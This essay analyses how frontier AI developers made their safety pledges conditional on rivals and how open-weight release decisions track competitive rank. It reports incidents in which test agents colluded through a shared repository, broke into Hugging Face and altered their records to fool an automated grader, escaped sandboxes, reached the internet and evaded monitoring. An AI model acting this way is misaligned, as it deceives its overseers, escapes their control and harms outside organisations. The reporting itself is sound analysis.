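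## Safety promises rewritten and training paused in 2025 and 2026

The safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024 mostly promised that a company would hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. By early 2026, the largest American developers had made that promise depend, to different degrees, on what their competitors did, so they could cite their rivals as an excuse for moving fast. Accidents in the summer of 2026 then gave them reasons to stop regardless of their competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training.

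### Promises that depend on rivals

The December 2023 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk left after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger in the world has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

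| Developer | Earlier promise | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: no release above "medium" risk after safeguards | April 2025: may loosen safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if safeguards aren't ready, "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other precautions | February 2025: adopting the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
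| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, if Meta can't reduce the risk | Same document: the word "uniquely" makes the promise depend on what other tools can do |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models whenever safeguards fall behind | February 2026: no pause without a significant lead over competitors |

The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework has much the same effect as a clause about rivals, which the framework lacks. If a rival's model could already help someone cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and Meta could continue. The Future of Life Institute's graders concluded in 2026 that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and Axios quotes them calling this "moving the goalposts".

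Such clauses assume that a safeguard on one model does little good if a criminal can get the same help from another. This reasoning is sound for one company deciding alone, but it goes wrong when several companies apply it in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless developer's model creates a 5% yearly chance of a major attack, and that each further company that loosens its safeguards adds one percentage point. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after five of them the chance has doubled to 10%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival wouldn't prevent this, because on a scale of 0 to 10, a company could cut its safeguards from 9 to 3 and still be ahead of a rival at 2.

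In the race game, a firm that would be careful if its rivals were careful might well write a clause like OpenAI's. It would also have reason to promise to tighten its safeguards when rivals tighten theirs, but OpenAI's clause only covers loosening them. Google DeepMind's wording could cover both. Each company judges for itself whether the condition holds, so the clause is just as useful to a firm that wanted to go fast anyway.

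### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its pledge had been the firmest. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers the company's own safety roadmap, risk reports and provisions for outside review. Its "Commitments Related to Competitors" are in an appendix. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy in the 29 months to February 2026 and four more between April and July. Many of the changes may be minor, but anyone relying on a promise in the policy has to check whether each new version keeps it.

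Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to *TIME* by saying that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky cited the pressure on staff to find no dangerous capabilities, since finding one could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. According to Gallagher, who quotes both men, Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure actually led Anthropic's staff to make unreasonable judgments.

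People disagree about whether the old pledge was unconditional. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. By 2025, a footnote also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quotes an earlier essay about such promises, which said that developers would delay "if needed". The participant argues that it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same essay had warned that responsible companies might end up bound by their promises while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

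The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints was better than commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow. It also worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The worry had some basis, since eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

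The timing supports the critics. In 2023 the dangerous capabilities were still distant, so the pledge barely constrained Anthropic, and it dropped the pledge when keeping it might have become a serious constraint. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because a developer's investors and compute suppliers wouldn't tolerate the loss. Both their explanation and Kaplan's rest on competitive pressure. But any of the three types in the race game would drop a promise to stop alone if it expected its rivals to continue, so the change shows only that Anthropic was unwilling to stop alone.

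### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, its benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the AI agents taking the test passed messages through a software repository that their sandboxes (closed test environments) shared. They broke into Hugging Face together, then altered the records of their work to fool the automated grader. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

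OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. According to its *Path to Astra*, for two weeks it stopped the training that prepared its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

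In between, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. OpenAI published these results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It also reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, but this does not rule out a difficult route, or one that the monitors would notice too late.

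By then training had been running for three weeks. The day before OpenAI's post, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

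Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, it said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Both companies paused without waiting for a rival to stop, which undercuts the strongest version of the claim that competition makes a unilateral pause impossible, although these pauses were short. If OpenAI was three months ahead of its nearest rival, 11 days would have used up about an eighth of its lead. A company that cared only about profit might also have paused until it had fixed the fault, because agents that break into other people's computers expose their developer to lawsuits and may drive away customers. OpenAI restarted once its own staff were satisfied. Waiting for outsiders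 to check the repairs would have been stronger evidence that safety came first, because it would have taken longer and left the decision partly to someone else.

### The calls to pace the frontier

The companies mostly waited for one another on the question of building more slowly, which is different from fixing a fault. In June Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with a report OpenAI published the same week, in which it argued that democratic governments must decide the rules, not "private companies acting alone". In July, employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose wording Fortune (2026) calls careful and slightly vague. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

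On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could outpace people's ability to control it. He also said that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable and no better behaved, might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been useless because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He argued that researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

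He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs the other companies, and in places the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

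Only the promise about evaluators was unconditional, and evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI", so Anthropic wasn't offering to give up its commercial position.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not commit xAI to anything. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported evaluators and deliberate pacing but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies. Zuckerberg opposed an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that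 he pointed to Meta's decision to delay Muse without demanding that its rivals do the same.

Zuckerberg's position could fit a firm that wants to race or one that thinks the danger is small. But because he says that Meta's own interests are enough to make it careful, he can't easily blame the competition if Meta later cuts corners.

The American Conservative argues that the essay is a bid for a cartel, because rules that established firms can afford would crush newcomers. Anthropic's finances give this some support. Most of its spending on compute goes to training, research and internal use, so an agreement that slowed every developer could save it a great deal of money while keeping it near the front. The magazine also points out that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has received money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is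 married to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic later hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. But if Anthropic wanted only to keep its rank, it had no need to let in outside evaluators before its rivals agreed to do the same.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Meta, which opposed a general slowdown, and Anthropic, which wanted one, both signed, so signing is weak evidence of what a company would give up.

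A slowdown that needed the Trump government's help was unlikely in September, because Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", so Amodei risked little by proposing one. The November elections made legislation more likely, and Amodei then asked for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed a law with speed limits on AI that builds its own successors and described what Anthropic had already done without one.

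### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic was moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and building computer systems to better protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic had also delayed general releases, and Amodei called the delays costly.

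This was more than Anthropic had promised. Mowshowitz read its October prospectus as ruling out any pacing on its own apart from the evaluators, and as treating AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan. In February Kaplan had said Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments. In November it gave up perhaps half of a three-month lead without a promise from anyone. So it was able to pause briefly, and in February it could have kept a limited version of its pledge, such as a promise to wait up to two months for missing safeguards.

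It is harder to judge how much Anthropic gave up. Customers wanted more compute than the company had, so chips that weren't training a new model could earn money. The run may also not have been ready, since Anthropic was still building the systems meant to protect it. Moving staff is better evidence of a sacrifice, because an engineer who works on security for six weeks isn't working on the next model. Amodei didn't tie these steps to what rivals did, but without numbers an outsider can't tell how large the sacrifice was.

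Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of how much of Anthropic's caution depends on others, because Amodei recommends the longer wait for everyone but Anthropic won't adopt it alone. In the race game, a reciprocator or an opportunist would behave this way.

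| Step | Did it depend on others? | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in August | No | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's pause in September | No | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier reinforcement learning | No | Lasted several weeks |
| Evaluators inside the companies | Anthropic went first and OpenAI promised to match it | Anthropic had begun working with them |
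| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | In force until January |
| Limits on the pace of the whole industry | Yes, on rivals and governments | None |
| White House accord | Six companies signed together | Signed, with no means of enforcement |

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Calvin and Amodei argued in October, before Anthropic announced the delay. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Four concerned speed: a team designing the company's own chips, the compute deals, Claude's leading role in 26% of its research and development, and heavy use of compute to speed up that research. Two were the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy and a weaker document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53. Two more were company statements, and the last was the leaked draft bill.

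Amodei replied with nine items of his own, which he said "far outweigh" Calvin's. They were Anthropic's part in SB 53, its strong filters against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos, his June essay on AI policy, the clash with the Pentagon, support for export controls, the refusal to sell to companies based in China, its detailed safety reports, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He said Calvin's items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. He defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better.

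The questions for both lists are what Anthropic passed up and whether a company that wanted only market share would have chosen the same.

| Conduct | Listed by | What Anthropic passed up | Would a company seeking only market share do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the pledge to pause | Calvin | A promise that might have stopped its training | Yes |
| A separate, weaker document for SB 53 | Calvin | Legal force for its fuller policy | Yes |
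| Using Claude to speed up its own research | Calvin | A slower and more closely checked pace | Yes |
| Strict biological filters | Amodei | Sales to some legitimate biologists | Probably weaker ones |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Amodei | A powerful customer's goodwill | Probably not |
| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Amodei | Revenue | Perhaps, to keep its models from rivals |
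| Giving away 5% of its stock | Amodei | Part of the shareholders' wealth | Perhaps, for goodwill before the share sale |

The SB 53 document is one of Calvin's stronger points, because Anthropic already had a detailed framework that it could have used. Gallagher describes the document it used instead as defining levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. A company might reasonably leave ambitious commitments out of a legal document for fear that a court would treat each one as a legal duty. Still, Anthropic chose to be legally bound by the document that would constrain it less.

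The two statements are weaker evidence of goals. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to misconfigured tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and it later retracted this. After the White House accord, it commented that "you can’t do safety from second place". This second statement affects Amodei's main defence, his theory of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic has to move fast to do good. If that is right, speed can't count against its mission. But in a footnote to his November essay, he grants that the method still works for a company that isn't in the lead, only less powerfully. By his own account, then, slowing down would set the mission back but wouldn't defeat it.

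Anthropic also changed its position on the draft bill, plainly in part because of criticism. When *Politico* published the draft, a spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Within two weeks, Amodei was counting the bill among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

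The Pentagon dispute is the best item on Amodei's list. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its limits on military use of Claude, including for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon denied that those limits were the issue. Platformer argued that they were, because so few laws restrict the government's use of AI that nothing else would have stopped such surveillance. Anthropic won admirers by refusing, but it couldn't have counted on their support to outweigh the anger of an administration that could block its models.

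The biological filters also deserve weight because Anthropic has little market incentive to filter strictly against a danger that would fall mostly on other people, though fear of lawsuits and government restrictions gives it some. Amodei says the company has blocked possible attempts to use its models for weapons. The stock gift involves much more money. At the market value of about $1.3 trillion reported by Scripps News, 5% of the company would be worth $65 billion. But the fund's shares carry no votes, and the gift doesn't require Anthropic to build or release anything differently.

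Most of Calvin's items are about how fast Anthropic builds, and most of Amodei's are about who may use its models and for what, so both men can be right. Anthropic had given up sales and political favour to prevent misuse, but nothing on Amodei's list had slowed its own training. A company that thought misuse was the main danger would behave this way without hypocrisy. However, Amodei's September essay listed self-improving AI first among his reasons to slow down, and that danger comes from the work on Calvin's list.

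The pretraining delay a month later was the kind of sacrifice that Amodei's reply lacked. It may have been partly a response to critics like Calvin. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could tell whether the run had been ready to start in November. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

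## Open-weight promises and competitive position

Anyone can check whether a company has published a model's weights, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a training run was ready to start. Companies have also publicly changed their positions on releasing weights, on known dates, while independent testers were scoring their models. An observer can therefore compare a company's statements about openness with how far ahead or behind the company was at the time.

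### What a company gives up and gains

When a company publishes a model's weights, other firms can run the model and sell access to it. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, and Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) names seven services that offered it to customers at launch. Meta has to compete on price with all seven, none of which paid to train the model. Meta also loses control over who uses the model, and users can remove its safeguards with further training.

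A company that releases a model's weights gets adoption in return. Zuckerberg said in March 2025 that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models a billion times, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable*, and developers who build products around one model tend to stay with its successors. Outside programmers make an open model run faster and on cheaper machines, and the company can use their work. Openness also attracts researchers, who like others to build on their work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing was more a cultural choice than a commercial one and made his company more attractive to talented people.

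A company that earns its money from other products can benefit from cheap AI. Economists call two products complements if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper. Meta sells advertising next to what people read and watch, and Alibaba rents out servers. If good AI costs almost nothing, Meta's apps improve and Alibaba's customers need more servers.

An invented example shows how these gains compare with lost sales. A model earns its developer $90 million a month while no open model is as good, and $20 million a month once one is. Publishing the weights at launch therefore costs the developer $70 million for every month its advantage would have lasted. If adoption, free improvements and recruits are worth $150 million in total, and the advantage would have lasted L months, publishing pays only if

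70 × L < 150, which means L < 2.1.

A developer four months ahead of the best open model would lose $280 million and gain $150 million by publishing its model's weights, so it keeps the model closed. Two months later, it would lose only $140 million, so publishing becomes profitable. A developer whose model is no better than the open ones loses nothing by publishing, and neither does one that doesn't sell access to its models.

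This is the reasoning behind the hypothesis that trailing companies publish their model weights and leading companies withhold them. The hypothesis predicts that a company will change its position on openness soon after its rank changes, even if its models have become no more or less dangerous. It also predicts that companies that sell access to leading models will publish only small or old ones, and that companies with another main business will stay open longer. In the example, though, what a developer loses by publishing depends on its lead over the best open model, not on its distance from the best closed one, so a company that is third overall may still have a lot to lose.

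### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. To measure the lag on a given day, it takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the leading model at that time was not significantly better.

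The four-month lag is probably an underestimate. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it outscores the closed model in at least 5% of re-estimates made from resampled benchmark results. The lag grows to six months if the open model's main estimate has to be higher. The average gap of 8 points is also about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

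The lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The lag also seems to have been longer in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate benchmark, WeirdML, found that Meta's largest Llama 3 model matched GPT-4 only after more than a year.

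Buyers care whether a model can do their work, which a lag in months doesn't measure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that alarmed American developers in January 2025. They think two Chinese open models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. If so, a lead of a few months now protects a developer's sales less than it used to.

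### The record from 2019 to 2026

The numbers in brackets are Epoch AI's index scores, except in the last row, which uses a different index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Company | Rank at the time | What it had said or done | What it released | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | OpenAI | Ahead in text generation | Promised to release in stages | GPT-2, open in full by November | Time to watch for misuse |
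| June 2020 | OpenAI | Ahead | Expected to publish less over time | GPT-3, closed | Revenue, size, control of misuse |
| Feb 2024 | Mistral | Behind OpenAI | Made its name with open models | Mistral Large, closed | Sales pay for research |
| July 2024 | Meta | Close behind the leaders | Called open source the way forward | Llama 3.1, open | It didn't sell access, and openness was safer |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek | A few months behind OpenAI | Said it would not close its models | R1, open | Talent and a strong community |
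| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | First (GPT-5, 150) | Promised an open model "in months" | gpt-oss-120b, open (141) | Wide access to American AI |
| Aug 2025 | xAI | Near the top (Grok 4, 147) | Promised to open old models once new ones were stable | Grok 2.5, open; Grok 4 stayed closed | A newer model had replaced it |
| Sept 2025 | Alibaba | Behind the leaders | Published Qwen3-235B in July (146) | Qwen3-Max, closed (145) | None at launch |
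| April 2026 | Meta | Just behind the leaders (155; best closed 158, best open 150) | Promised care over what it opened | Muse Spark, closed | None; it hoped to open later versions |
| Aug 2026 | Meta | Behind the leaders | Repeated in April that open models would come | Muse Glimmer, open | Spreading power, American leadership |
| Oct 2026 | Meta | Near the top (56; leader 58) | Promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Wonder, closed; Muse Spark Open, three days later | Advanced AI shouldn't belong to a few companies |

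OpenAI was an early leader that published its models. In February 2019 it released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It kept the next model, GPT-3, closed and sold access through an API, which let customers' software use the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's reasons were that sales would pay for research, that few people could run so large a model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused it.

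When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was for the moment a more important reason than safety. This is unusually good evidence of OpenAI's motives, because it would have been more flattering to say that safety was the main reason.

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights, and he replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy (Willison, 2025). In the same session he said that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years" (Thurrott, *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*). The hypothesis predicts this timing. Fortune (2025) cites industry insiders who thought DeepSeek was only part of the explanation, because business customers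 also wanted models they could adapt and inspect.

The open model that OpenAI then published, gpt-oss-120b, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index. That was about the same as OpenAI's own o3-mini from January and below the 146 of Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, released eleven days earlier. Two days after publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scored 150 and stayed closed. Altman's regret therefore led OpenAI to publish a model that few customers would have paid a premium for, while it kept selling its best one.

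### Meta's reversals

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them, and that Meta needed to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. He said publishing Llama didn't cut into Meta's revenue because Meta's business was not selling access to models. He expected Llama to be the most advanced model in the industry from the following year, so he was at least claiming that Meta would keep its models open even when it led.

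Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025, and it disappointed many developers. On 30 July, Zuckerberg's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, which set out his goal of personal superintelligence for everyone, said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta's own products or, for selected partners, a private preview. Fortune (2026) noted that this access was more restrictive than access to rivals' paid models.

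Muse Spark's scores make the commercial motive plausible. On Epoch AI's index, it was less than 3 points behind the best closed model and 5 points ahead of the best open one. Releasing its weights would have given every competitor the best open model. Meta could also use the model to improve its own products and, later, to earn money from developers.

Four months later Meta changed course again. It published Muse Glimmer, which Fortune (2026) describes as a family of models for laptops, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. It had done so by 15 October, three days after launching a stronger model, Muse Wonder, with closed weights. Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reports that the full version tied for second place on Artificial Analysis's index. It also reports that the base version cost developers $4 per million tokens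 (fragments of words) of input and $20 per million of output, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

By October, Meta had much less competitive advantage to lose by publishing Muse Spark than it had in April. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports Meta's own test results, in which Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding benchmark and China's open Kimi K3 scored 85. Muse Spark Open did better than Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools. Customers could already get a better open coding model, and Meta still charged for its best model, Muse Wonder. This matches the invented example, in which a developer publishes a model once most of its advantage has gone.

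Zuckerberg had an explanation that doesn't depend on rank. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he argued that the main danger is one company or government controlling superintelligence. He wrote that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He called it the "most dangerous scenario" for labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A company that sells its best model by subscription isn't keeping it for itself, so Muse Wonder doesn't contradict the letter. Open weights, a free app and a $200 monthly plan would all satisfy his principle, so Meta can choose whichever suits its position.

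### Cases that break the pattern

Mistral, a French company, became known for open models such as Mistral 7B, then launched a closed flagship, Mistral Large, in February 2024, when it was clearly behind OpenAI. Alibaba similarly followed its open Qwen models with the closed Qwen3-Max in 2025. Anthropic sold access to Claude from the start without publishing its weights, although it was then a small company with a weaker model than OpenAI's. All three companies kept their best models closed while trailing the leaders. Alibaba's competitive position is unlikely to have been the reason, since Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max was about as capable as the company's open model, though the estimate for Qwen3-Max is very uncertain.

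GPT-2 is an exception in the other direction, because OpenAI published it while ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had no sales to lose because it didn't yet sell access to a language model, but it did by the time GPT-3 was ready. This explains OpenAI's turn to closed models better than Microsoft's $1 billion investment, the cause PYMNTS gives, because Microsoft invested in July 2019 and OpenAI still released the full GPT-2 four months later.

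These exceptions suggest a narrower hypothesis, that a company closes a model when it can charge more for it than for the open alternatives. A model's rank matters because it affects what customers will pay, but it also matters whether the company has paying customers for its models at all. Mistral and Anthropic needed revenue from models, while Meta in 2024 did not. This hypothesis fits more of the cases, but that is weak evidence because it was drawn from them. Releases after 2026 will be a fairer test. If a company sold access to the world's best model while publishing its weights at launch, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

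Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek wouldn't close its models, but that promise hasn't been tested because DeepSeek has never had the best model. Epoch AI's table lists all of DeepSeek's main models as open, including V3.2, which scored 146 in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 scored 154. If DeepSeek takes the lead and keeps publishing its models, that will be much better evidence of a commitment to openness than its releases so far.

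### Rival explanations

Misuse is a real reason to withhold weights. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Zuckerberg argues that spreading such abilities makes everyone safer because defenders use them too. That may be right over several years, but an attacker with a working exploit has the advantage until users get the fix. In biology, Zuckerberg himself relies on controlling physical materials, not on everyone having the same model.

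It is difficult to tell whether a company withholds a model because of misuse or competition, since either motive would lead it to publish at about the time open rivals catch up. Once an open model is just as dangerous, a developer worried about misuse has less reason to withhold its own. The two motives would lead to different choices about a model that has little commercial value left but has a dangerous skill that no open model matches. A developer worried about misuse would withhold that model or remove the skill, while one that cared only about sales would publish it. Meta did some extra safety training on Muse Spark Open and said that the model had passed its release criteria. Outsiders could compare the model's hacking and biology scores with those of open rivals to see how much Meta had held back.

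OpenAI also gave some evidence of concern in July 2025, when Altman delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests. The delay lasted less than a month, and other companies' models were ahead of gpt-oss, so OpenAI lost little by waiting.

Competitors can copy a published model completely, and they can still copy much of a closed one by training their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. In the week of Altman's remark, OpenAI was alleging that DeepSeek might have taken its intellectual property, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman*, which quotes TechCrunch. Fear of copying is more a reason why leaders close their models than a rival explanation, since followers have less worth copying. The companies' positions on distillation fit this. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for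 help against large-scale distillation. In August Zuckerberg defended distillation as the right to learn from anything one can observe. Now that Meta sells a model near the top, it has more to lose from distillation, so its position may change.

Companies may keep their largest models closed because they need to earn back the cost of training them. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute as training gpt-oss-120b, although its estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. But Llama 3.1 took more compute to train than GPT-4, and Meta released the weights anyway, because it expected to earn the money back from advertising.

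Law explains little of the timing. Meta complained of unpredictable rules in the European Union, and the Llama 4 licence excluded companies based there, but Meta still published the weights for everyone else. Zuckerberg said in August 2026 that restrictions on training data put American open models at a disadvantage. But the letter in which he asked for policy changes also announced Meta's return to open models, so the existing rules hadn't prevented it.

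New leaders could account for Meta's turn in 2025. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Meta paid $14.3 billion that June for 49% of the data company Scale AI and made its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer. In late July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, chief scientist of the new lab, and five days later he published his letter about being careful. The new team may well have persuaded him, or he may have hired it because he had already decided to compete with OpenAI for customers. But Wang was still in charge when Meta published Muse Spark's weights in October 2026, so a preference for closed models among the new leaders can't explain the whole sequence.

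Meta also gave its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg controls most of the company's votes, but if the directors ever blocked a release that would have been profitable, their decision could provide evidence that doesn't depend on his explanations.

### Broken promises and conditional intentions

A company breaks a promise about openness only if it said what it would publish and roughly when, and then didn't publish it. Few of the famous reversals meet that standard. Altman said in his Reddit answer that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him and that open models were not its "current highest priority", but headlines left out both qualifications. Two months later OpenAI did make a promise, to release an open model within months, and it kept that promise in August.

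OpenAI's original openness was also conditional, though outsiders couldn't have known to what extent. In its 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its dispute with him. OpenAI therefore changed its mind less between 2015 and GPT-3 than it seemed to, but it let people keep believing the name meant more than its founders had intended.

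Zuckerberg's 2024 letter argued for openness, but he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April that he hadn't committed Meta to releasing everything it made. He said Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing it would be irresponsible, and his July 2025 warning was consistent with that. When Meta closed Muse Spark, its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said only that the company hoped to open future versions. None of these statements bound Meta, so closing the model broke no promise. Even so, the reversal gave developers who had built products on Llama reason to feel misled, because in 2024 Zuckerberg had presented openness as safer for the world without suggesting that this depended on whether Meta sold access to its models.

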